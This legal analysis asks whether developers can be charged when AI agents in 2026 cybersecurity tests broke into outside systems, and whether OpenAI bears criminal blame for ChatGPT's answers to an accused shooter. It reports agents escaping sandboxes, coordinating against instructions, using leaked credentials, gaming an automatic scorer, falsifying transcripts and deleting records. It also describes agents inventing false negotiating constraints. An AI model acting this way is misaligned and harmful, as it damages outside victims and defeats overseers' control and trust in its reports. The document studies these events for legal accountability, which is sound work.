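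The government replied that the comma after "authorization" separated "intentionally" from the damage. The judges did not think a comma could settle the matter, so they looked at how Congress had changed the text. The 1984 version had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with a single "intentionally" before the access. Morris argued that other parts of the Act have two such words only because they require two different states of mind, so one word could cover both the access and the damage if the state of mind was the same. But the 1984 version had repeated the same word, and the court inferred from this that Congress had dropped the second one on purpose. It upheld the conviction, despite a House committee report that had called the new offence "malicious damage".

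Congress's reason for replacing "knowingly" with "intentionally" is at least as important for AI agents. The Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to punish people who meant to intrude, and to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. It worried that "knowingly" might cover someone who stumbled into another person's files. The 1986 Act therefore required proof that defendants intended to enter, without requiring proof that they intended harm, and Morris had plainly intended to enter.

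Congress has since rewritten the section, but section 1030(a)(5)(C) still has this structure. It covers intentional access without authorisation that causes damage and loss, whether or not the person expected them. The Act now protects practically any computer connected to the internet.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. A research model that the company never meant to release caused most of the trouble, but a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

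OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give the dates. For criminal law, what people at the company knew on each date matters as much as what the agents did.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
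| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software service | Responders traced an alert to the test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover and closed the known gaps; those in charge did not grasp that agents were coordinating |
| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet | Staff had restarted the tests on 7 July |
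| 10–13 July | Entered Hugging Face's systems, using other people's leaked credentials among other means | No sign that anyone had noticed |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert on the 19th led staff to stop the runs; they made the link to Hugging Face on the 20th and announced it on the 21st |

Hugging Face runs a large public platform for AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used other people's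 accounts on four other services.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and seem to have gone into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's first account said that they were after the answers, but the CFAA treats either as obtaining information. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents.

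Agents joined in even though they wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One passage that OpenAI published reads, "This is arguably unauthorized." If a human intruder had written that sentence, it would come close to proving the required state of mind.

The independent inquiry covered mainly 7 to 13 July. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the way OpenAI had investigated. It also had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and it called those tools often unreliable. The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but the account of what staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI alone, so the middle and right-hand columns of the table rest on very different evidence. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September cited both evidence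 of a wider campaign than the company had disclosed and reports that it had restricted independent auditing.

### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. In each case, Anthropic had instructed its model Claude to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Neither firm had known of the intrusions, nor had the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time it published the report.

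In the first incident, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model looked over roughly 9,000 outside targets and broke into one. Unlike the other two, it stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

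In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, by an early version of Opus 4.6. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records as well as copying them. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which was that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It now found that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers altered the record to make it clearer, though not certain, that the setting was real. These findings reflect badly on the model but have less effect on criminal liability, which depends on whether the people running the test believed that it was sealed.

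The Associated Press' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Meta and Google made similar disclosures. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let a model reach the internet and hack another company. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), Meta also ran its test with Irregular. If so, one supplier's setup may have raised the same question for two developers.

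On 23 September the New York Times described at least four more incidents involving OpenAI's agents at government and university sites, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). Aleinikov wrote in *Rogue AI Agents Hacked a Government Website* (2026) that agents had broken into three sites, including an Australian government service, and that both OpenAI and Australia's prime minister had confirmed it.

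Most of the activity at US agencies was milder. OpenAI said on 25 September that its agents had visited two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and used Census Bureau data, all of it public, as Huamani and Burke reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Cable, Chiu and colleagues, working with the AI research lab Transluce, then traced aggressive probing at the White House, several federal departments and agencies in five states. Their report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), also described failed break-in attempts at the US Department of Education and at Library and Archives Canada. They found no case in these records of an agent obtaining non-public information, and could not clearly tie all of the activity to OpenAI.

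Similar incidents involving Anthropic's models became public in October. The models had exploited basic software flaws, got around limits on public data and submitted forms they should not have, some of them on federal, state and local government sites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one form in which a model told a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that agents also sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load.

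### Access and authorisation

A CFAA case begins with someone accessing a computer. Morris never logged in to most of the machines his worm entered, but the court treated the worm's entries as his without discussing the point. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) also cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case about a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car. The judge held that the owner had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires. Acting through software is therefore not a defence in itself. But Morris and Porsche both sent their code where they wanted it to go. No court has decided whether a developer "accesses" a machine that its agent chose on its own.

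The access must also be without authorisation. Morris argued that he had only exceeded his authority, because he was a legitimate user of computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, which were on the same network. The court disagreed because he had used ordinary network programs for something unrelated to their intended function, and because the worm spread to machines where he had no account.

On that test, the Hugging Face intrusion was clearly unauthorised. The agents used other people's credentials and entered parts of the company's systems that are closed to outsiders. Some of the owners had carelessly left their credentials exposed on the internet, but that doesn't give strangers permission to use them. Hugging Face's chief executive later thanked OpenAI for its cooperation, which might make the company a less willing witness, but it doesn't make the access authorised, because consent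 has to exist at the time of access.

A charge of unauthorised access would probably fail for most of the activity on US government sites. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, thought that collecting data from pages open to everyone is probably not access "without authorization", even if the owner objects. An agent that reads public Census figures in a way the site's rules forbid is in much the same position. Visa forms and police tip lines are also open to the public, so a prosecutor would have to look at the content of what the agents submitted. But the federal offence of making false statements requires that a person made them knowingly and wilfully, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have known that the forms existed.

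The failed attempt at the Education Department comes closer to hacking, and the CFAA punishes attempts. But an attempt generally requires a person who was trying to commit the offence, which makes the problem of intent worse.

### Who intended the access, and what they knew

The state of mind is the hardest element. Under the Justice Department's written policy on CFAA charges, quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors need evidence that the defendant, when acting, knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The policy doesn't bind the courts, but it governs which cases federal prosecutors bring. It is also close to the Senate committee's reasons for choosing "intentionally".

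On the published facts, Anthropic's intrusions don't meet this test. Staff at Anthropic and Irregular thought the agents were attacking made-up companies inside a closed environment. They were careless, since either firm could have checked the connection or read the logs sooner, but they could not have intended to enter outside systems that they didn't know the agents could reach.

OpenAI's position is worse because by 5 July its responders knew that agents in this test had taken over an internal service. But the service belonged to OpenAI, and a company can hardly commit unauthorised access to its own computers. Staff who knew only about that break-in did not know of any facts that made access to Hugging Face unauthorised.

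The internal team that saw forbidden internet access in late May knew that agents could reach the internet, which is more useful to a prosecutor. It would help to know whether anyone on that team also knew what the agents had done there. Agents had already used leaked Hugging Face credentials during training in May, though OpenAI doesn't say in its report that anyone noticed at the time.

To argue that running the tests again on 7 July amounted to intending the result, a prosecutor would need to show something like practical certainty that it would happen, which is the Model Penal Code's standard for knowledge. But staff had just closed the gaps they knew about, so they could reasonably expect the agents to stay contained, even if they should have been less confident. They were already shutting the runs down when they learned about Hugging Face on 20 July. If they had let the agents continue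 inside another company's systems for even a day after that, the required state of mind would have been much easier to prove.

Some agents' reasoning did identify the attack as unauthorised. But an agent is not a person whom the CFAA can punish, and under the ordinary American and English rules on corporate guilt, software's state of mind cannot be attributed to a company.

### The harm, and the argument from recklessness

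If a prosecutor could prove intentional access, the rest would be fairly simple. Section 1030(a)(2) requires only that the intruder obtain information, which happened at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's more serious incidents. Section 1030(a)(4) requires an intent to defraud. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but no person intended to defraud anyone.

The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying files may not meet that definition, but Opus 4.7's deletion of records probably does. Hugging Face's costs in investigating the intrusion would count as loss, which section 1030(a)(5)(C) requires in addition to damage.

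Cohen and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, think section 1030(a)(5)(B) is the most promising charge because it mentions recklessness. On their view, a company that turns off a capable agent's safeguards and leaves it any route to the outside has disregarded a known risk. The facts at OpenAI fit that description well. But the text they quote covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must still be intentional. This division, which the court also found in the 1986 Act, helps the company here.

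One damage offence, section 1030(a)(5)(A), does not require access. It covers someone who knowingly transmits a program or command and intentionally causes damage, such as a person who sends out a destructive virus. A developer that wanted no damage is even further from guilt under this provision than under the others.

### What *Morris* does for a prosecutor

*Morris* would still be useful at a trial. Under it, a defendant cannot escape liability by saying that nobody expected so much damage. The defendant also need not have chosen the victims, because Morris had no list of the machines his worm would reach. Nor would it help a company to say that it was doing research for a good cause, since Morris was convicted even though he said he wanted to expose weak security and tried to stop the worm when it spread out of control.

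Morris, however, wanted his program inside other people's computers. He wrote the code that got it in, and the court relied on evidence that the worm "was designed to spread to other computers" where he had no account. The closest equivalent at OpenAI is the instruction to break into the software named in the test, which was there for the agents to attack. A prosecutor could argue that the company intended a break-in and the agents merely changed the target, but intending to break into a target with its owner's permission is a different state of mind from intending to break in without it.

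Much depended on this in *Morris*, as small changes to the facts show. If Morris had tested the worm on a laboratory network that he believed was cut off, but someone had left a cable plugged in, the worm would have done the same damage. His access to the outside machines, however, would have been inadvertent, which the Senate committee did not want to criminalise. This is roughly Anthropic's case. If the worm had already broken out of its part of the laboratory once, and he had closed the hole and restarted it, only for it to find another, his case would be closer to OpenAI's. He would look reckless, and many people would want him punished, but he still would not have meant the worm to get out.

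### The British and Australian statutes

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to much the same result. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The maximum sentence is two years. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer or data, so Morris could not have defended himself under the Act by saying that he had not chosen which computers the worm entered.

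Section 3 carries a sentence of up to ten years and looks better suited to agents. It covers unauthorised acts, including acts a person causes, if the person intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing one. The person must still know that the act is unauthorised, so, as in the American statute, recklessness is enough for the harm but not for the intrusion. Parliament wrote this knowledge requirement into the offence, whereas US prosecutors find the awareness rule in their own department's policy.

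England's new rule on senior managers applies to these offences too. It would make a company guilty if the head of its testing programme knew that an agent was entering outside systems without permission and let it continue. It would not help a prosecutor on the facts that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, which is relevant because of the break-in at the government service, contains a similar offence. The person must intend to cause access to restricted data and know that the access is unauthorised. Contributing substantially to the access counts as causing it. That would make it easier to connect a developer with what its agent did, but the developer's state of mind would be as hard to prove as before.

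### Would it be a confession if an employee had done it?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the case against OpenAI at a Senate hearing at the end of September. Johnson quotes him as saying that any of the long reports on the incident would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

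That is right about the employees, who would have used stolen credentials, entered a stranger's systems, noted that this was arguably unauthorised and tampered with the record. But replacing the agents with employees also adds a human being who knew what was going on, the one thing the real case lacks. The comparison shows how complete the rest of the offence is, and it is a good argument for changing the law. It does not show that OpenAI is already guilty, because it assumes the knowledge that a prosecutor would have to prove.

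Even on the facts in the rewritten report, a court might not convict the company. Respondeat superior requires that the employees acted at least partly for their employer's benefit, and these employees would have been cheating on their employer's test. OpenAI says the attack did not even improve their scores. A prosecutor could answer that they were trying to finish the work OpenAI had given them, which often satisfies the requirement.

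The substitution also works less well for Anthropic. An employee whose manager had said that every machine in reach was part of an exercise could honestly deny knowing that the access was unauthorised. That defence would hold for the early hours of most of the intrusions. It would weaken once the employee saw that the target was real, as Opus 4.7 did, though the employee might still say that the real company seemed to be part of the exercise.

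Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, would not bring the case on the same facts: "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubts that an amendment aimed at AI would help, because computer crime laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. His view of the present law is the better one on the published evidence. Some lawyers reply that after several incidents no developer can claim ignorance, but that argument supports a charge of reckless deployment better than one that requires intentional access.

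### What officials have said, and whether anyone faces charges

The government's statements are inconsistent. In June, before the intrusions became public, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Cohen and colleagues, it directs the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The order explicitly covers the use of AI agents. But an executive order cannot change the elements of a crime, and because this one applies only to people who act "illegally", prosecutors must still prove a violation of the existing statute.

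Kash Patel, the FBI director, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau needed to go after people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to the Associated Press. He added that it could not punish people who had lawfully built something that a criminal then took and changed. Neither description fits OpenAI, which built its model lawfully and was running it when the model broke into Hugging Face, with no outside criminal involved. But if Patel meant that the FBI would pursue only the first group, none of the companies that have disclosed intrusions would be a target.

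Attorney General Todd Blanche was more open to a criminal investigation, saying that "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that". This commits the department to very little, since the dispute is about whether anyone has violated criminal law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it.

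No charges against a company or an individual over the intrusions were public at the beginning of October 2026, and the FBI had not announced an investigation as of 27 September. *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) reports that fifteen Republican state attorneys general had opened an inquiry into OpenAI by early August. Senator Josh Hawley had started another in Congress.

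In October a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately and to cooperate with law enforcement, which it called "not optional", Cross reported. Investigators will need that cooperation. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but at least two of Anthropic's victims learned of theirs only when the company told them. The developers also hold the records of who in each company knew what, and when.

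## Counting an AI agent's conduct and aims as the company's own

Ohm's exercise replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee," which supplied the guilty mind that a hacking charge over the 2026 intrusions lacks. Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, had already spent several years trying to turn a similar idea into a legal rule.

### Why automation shrinks liability

Under respondeat superior, a company generally commits an offence only if an employee has done something wrong. Diamantis argues that this rule worked while people did the company's work. Once software approves the loans, sets the prices and trades the shares, there are fewer employee decisions to attribute to the company, so its exposure to liability shrinks even if it runs the same business and does the same harm.

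Diamantis accepts that misconduct by software can be traced to its programmer when an employee designed it to break the law, as the poster sellers on Amazon did. But the programmers often work for a different firm. The harm may come from an interaction between one firm's program, a second firm's use of it and a third firm's hardware. In a large team, every line of code may be necessary to the misconduct without any one line being enough to cause it. A trained system can also go wrong when everyone did their job properly. Diamantis points out in a 2019 post for Oxford Law Blogs that finding a careless programmer doesn't help much, because many of the most important corporate offences require purpose or knowledge.

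He also predicts that if a company answers for its employees' misconduct but not its software's, it will have an incentive to replace people with programs, even ones that are not ready, to reduce its legal risk. This is plausible, though lower costs are probably a much stronger reason to automate, and the company can still face civil claims.

Diamantis proposes counting an algorithm's conduct as the company's only when the company both controls the algorithm and benefits from it. Companies are held responsible for employees for the same two reasons, and both often apply to software. Either test alone would be too broad. Control alone would make a cloud provider responsible for its customers' crimes because it can shut down any program on its machines, and benefit alone could reach a shop that profits from a forecasting program it has no power to change.

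A developer trying out its own agent easily meets this test. It is less clear who meets it when a business rents an agent. The developer trains the model and collects a subscription fee, while the customer chooses the task and keeps the profit, so the agent's conduct might count as both companies' own.

Diamantis addresses the proposal mainly to judges, because judges created respondeat superior and could extend it. It is reasonable to hope they will do so in civil cases. But in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the Supreme Court held that courts may not unexpectedly enlarge a criminal offence and apply the new reading to past conduct. A prosecution based on a statute would be much less vulnerable to this challenge.

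### Reading a state of mind from a pattern

Attributing the software's conduct to the company establishes only the actus reus. For the mens rea, Diamantis proposes that the law should treat a company using algorithms in place of employees as having the same state of mind as a company whose employees behaved in the same way. He attributes that state of mind to the company, with the pattern of conduct as evidence, and doesn't claim that the software has a mind.

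One of Diamantis's examples is a bank's program that trades on confidential information. Suppose the program buys shares shortly before 48 of 50 takeover announcements, and only the bank's advisory department knew about the takeovers. If human traders had this record, a jury would readily infer that they had used the information. Under respondeat superior, the prosecutor must still find an employee who knew what the program was doing. On his approach, the record itself could establish the bank's knowledge.

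A single trade before an announcement would prove very little, whether a program or a person made it. The approach therefore suits spoofing, where an agent may leave a record of thousands of orders to compare.

### An agent that cheats on its operator's test

The outcome under respondeat superior's own tests is less certain for the kind of agent that caused the 2026 intrusions. Suppose an operator forbids its agent to leave the test environment, but the agent, like those in the Hugging Face intrusion, enters another company's server to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. Suppose also that a court is willing to treat the agent as an employee.

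The conduct must fall within the scope of the job, and disobeying instructions does not take it outside that scope. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business, although his manager had told him not to, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction. The AI agent in the example was doing the type of work it had been given, but against the wrong target, so a prosecutor would probably win this point.

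The employee must also have meant to benefit the company, at least in part. Diamantis cites cases in which very little was enough to meet this requirement. In *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), a manager at a blood plasma business was involved in falsifying records, and the company argued that he was pursuing his own ambitions. The Fourth Circuit replied that his promotion depended on the company doing well. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1998), an executive used his employer's money for an illegal political contribution and hid the contribution from the employer. The company was still liable for his crimes because he could have hoped to win it influence.

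The cheating agent is harder to fit into these cases. Its score does not depend on the operator doing well, and a false result hurts an operator that wants to know what its agent can do. The nearest human equivalent may be a trainee who burgles another firm to steal the answers to his own employer's exam. A court could easily decide that he did it for himself. If the same agent broke into a server to finish a paying customer's project, the operator would clearly benefit.

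The control-and-benefit test avoids this difficulty because a court would ask who profits from the agent in general, not whether the particular act helped. The test would therefore attribute the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI even if the agents gained nothing by it. If a court also inferred the company's state of mind from what hundreds of agents did with other people's credentials, that inference would supply the missing element of the CFAA charge.

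### A definition of intent for agents

A more direct approach is to ask what the agent itself was trying to do. That requires a definition of intent that does not depend on feelings or consciousness. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of why it acted, so the agent would have had no reason to act that way if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

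In simplified form, let *a* be what the agent did, *b* something else it could have done, and *O* an outcome of *a*. Write V(x) for the score the agent can expect from doing x, and V_O(x) for the score it can expect from x if *O* is going to happen whatever it does. The agent intended *O* if, for some available *b*,

V(a) > V(b) and V_O(b) ≥ V(a).

The first inequality says that the agent had a reason to prefer *a*. The second says that guaranteeing *O* would have removed it.

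The cheating agent, for example, earns 100 points for passing the test. If it works honestly, it has a 20 per cent chance of passing, so its expected score is 20 points. If it breaks into the server and learns how the scorer works, its chance rises to 90 per cent, but it loses 5 points for the extra steps, so its expected score is 85. The break-in also deletes some of the other company's records, which does not affect the agent's score.

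| Outcome assured in advance | Expected score without breaking in | Is breaking in (85 points) still better? | Did the agent intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Yes | |
| The agent knows how the scorer works | 90 | No | Yes |
| The agent has access to the server | 90 | No | Yes, as a means |
| The records are gone | 20 | Yes | No |

This matches a distinction criminal lawyers already make. People intend their goals and the means they choose, but not every side effect. The agent would still have caused the deletion knowingly if it was practically certain the deletion would happen. The difference between intent and knowledge would matter under the CFAA, since only some of its offences require intentional damage.

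Investigators could turn the test into an experiment by giving a saved copy of the agent the same task several hundred times and leaving a description of the scorer in its folder in half of the runs. If the agent broke in during 60 per cent of the runs without the description and 2 per cent of the runs with it, it would be hard to deny that the agent broke in to get that information.

The formula is harder to apply to real agents than to the example. A language model at work usually has no written score, so its preferences have to be inferred from its behaviour, which small changes of wording can alter. The result also depends on which alternatives are in the table. If the only alternative were to do nothing, the agent could expect no points from it even if it already had the scorer's details, so under the formula it would not have intended to learn them. Opposing experts would argue about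 this at a trial. These problems are serious, but lawyers face similar ones when they ask what a person would have done in different circumstances.

### What behaviour can show

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that the law doesn't need to settle whether software really has intentions. They see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, which courts have always constructed from outward conduct. For example, a contract can bind someone who privately meant it as a joke, and a company can be guilty although it has no mind. On this view, a court should ask whether treating an agent's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the particular rule.

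Researchers tested whether AI agents show the kinds of behaviour from which courts infer intent. In one experiment, an agent had to set up a working server while the researchers introduced missing software, permission errors and other failures. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never simply repeated a failed command. In another experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached agreement, and while negotiating they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

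The server experiment is only modest evidence of intent. It shows that the agent stuck to its assigned goal, which few people would dispute, but a prosecutor usually needs to know about a harmful step that nobody asked for. The experiment did not compare runs in which such a step was useful with runs in which it was pointless. The negotiation results are more relevant because an invented budget limit is a false statement that helps get a better price. If an agent's aims counted as the company's, such statements could supply the intent to deceive that fraud requires.

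Gervais and Nay would readily bind a company to a contract that its agent negotiated, but they reject attributing criminal intent to the software, because punishment requires someone it makes sense to blame. For crimes, they look to the people who released the agent and what those people knew about the risks. Their functional theory of intent would therefore change criminal law much less than contract law.

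*Operational Agency* uses an agent's behaviour as evidence about people. A court would treat how far the system pursued goals as a proxy for intent, what it could predict as a proxy for foresight, and what safeguards it had as a proxy for reasonable care. It would then draw a graph linking the system to its developer, its user, and the companies that adapted and deployed it, to see whose choices led to the harm. In the paper's running example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several more agents that copy large amounts of protected material.

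This would be a sensible way to organise a complicated case, and its attention to safeguards is an advantage over simple attribution. But the proxy for intent is weak, because an agent can pursue a goal relentlessly whether its developer was a fraudster or a careful engineer, so goal-directedness alone is little evidence of the developer's intent. The paper's five case studies come from tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, most of which don't generally require proof of a guilty mind beyond reasonable doubt.

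### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), think it is a mistake to look for an AI program's intent. They argue that current programs do not have intentions as people do, so rules that depend on intent could give immunity to anyone who acts through a program. They would hold the people and companies behind the program to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, or presume that those people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

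Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. An American public figure suing for libel must prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule exists so that fear of lawsuits does not silence people. A language model that makes up a scandal has no malice, but it also has no freedom of speech to protect and no fear of lawsuits. They would compare the model to a defective product and ask whether the companies involved took reasonable steps, such as filtering its output. For copyright, they suggest that a company that made sufficient efforts to reduce infringement should have a defence.

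This approach is attractive in civil law, where the usual result is a payment, but it is poorly suited to serious crimes. The defendant would be a person or a company, not the program, and the reasons for requiring a guilty mind apply fully to people. It also faces a constitutional obstacle. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court reversed a murder conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jurors might have thought this relieved the state of its duty to prove intent. A prosecutor in a fraud or hacking case could not rely on the same presumption against a developer.

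A legislature could avoid the problem by creating a new offence that requires only negligence. The company would then be guilty of carelessness with an agent, which is different from fraud and usually less serious, but may well be the accurate description of what the company did.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Prosecutors in Florida are investigating whether a chatbot's answers can make its developer a party to murder. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded six others. A year later James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read the conversations between ChatGPT and the accused, Phoenix Ikner. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised Ikner on which gun and ammunition to use, and on where and when he could find the most victims. *Uthmeier wants penalties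 for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that Ikner also asked how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) bases the investigation on Florida law, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. The office subpoenaed OpenAI's organisation charts and its policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. Uthmeier admitted that he was not sure the company had committed a crime, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). He later extended the investigation to the killing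 of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, whose suspected killer had also used ChatGPT. As of October 2026, no charges against OpenAI were public.

The office's summary of the law leaves out intent, the hardest element. Florida's standard jury instruction requires that the defendant consciously intended the crime to happen, and said or did something that was meant to help or encourage it and did. The Supreme Court's decision in *Rosemond* sets a similar standard for aiding a federal crime.

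If nobody at OpenAI saw the conversation before the shooting, then nobody there could have intended to help with it. The company certainly knew in general that some users would plan crimes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court held unanimously that similar general knowledge was not enough to make social media companies liable. The companies knew that the Islamic State group used their services, but they had offered it the same service as everyone else. A prosecutor could reply that ChatGPT composes its answers for one user at a time, which makes it more like an adviser than a feed of other people's posts. That difference gives some support to the claim that ChatGPT helped, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI intended to help.

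Attributing ChatGPT's own aims to OpenAI would not clearly supply the missing intent. Under the counterfactual test, ChatGPT intended the shooting only if the shooting was part of the reason for its answers. It would presumably have given the same answer about the busiest time on campus to someone planning a bake sale. On Diamantis's approach, the evidence that matters is ChatGPT's general pattern of conduct, which is to answer questions for almost anyone. A human adviser with that habit would be dangerously indifferent but would not want people dead.

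Uthmeier's comparison is stronger if the conversation is taken as a whole. A jury would be very suspicious of a person who explained when the most people would be around just after discussing how many deaths make the news. Investigators could test whether ChatGPT regularly behaves this way by replaying the conversation with more and fewer signs of what the user was planning. If it kept helping after the plan became obvious, that would support a finding of recklessness, or perhaps knowledge, against whoever was responsible for ChatGPT, but not a finding of intent to kill.

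Uthmeier also argues that OpenAI should at least have alerted the police in response to the questions. A failure to act is a crime only where the law imposes a duty to act, and even then a murder charge would need proof of the state of mind required for murder.

### OpenAI's defence in the civil cases

OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not responsible for the shooting and that it gave the police information about the suspect's account afterwards. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it asked a federal court to dismiss three civil suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. It has also raised a First Amendment defense, which the widow of one victim disputes.

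The argument about factual information works for many of the individual answers, because supplying a fact that anyone can look up is weak evidence of wanting a crime to happen. It fails as a general rule, because someone who gives a burglar the correct alarm code has supplied a fact and also helped with a burglary. Whether ChatGPT is a product matters for product liability but not for a charge of murder.

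Free speech is not a complete defence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit allowed a civil suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which a murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, so the case mostly shows how much proof of intent helps a plaintiff or prosecutor.

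Florida brought its own civil case on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while failing to warn of its dangers. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state also accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Uthmeier made a further filing in the case in September, seeking to stop OpenAI's development work. The state has a lower burden of proof in the civil case, and the allegations about marketing concern what OpenAI's own people said and knew.

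### The proposed Florida offence

On 8 September Uthmeier proposed a law that would let prosecutors seek criminal penalties against companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. It would cover any business that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including any business with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and a suspension of the company's business in the state.

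Uthmeier justified the idea much as Diamantis might, by pointing to control and benefit. He said a chatbot cannot be charged, but prosecutors can charge the company that "designed it, trained it, and collected the subscription". But the proposal is broader, because owning, controlling or distributing the system would each be enough. A shop that sold phones with a chatbot installed would be a distributor, though it could not retrain the chatbot or change its settings.

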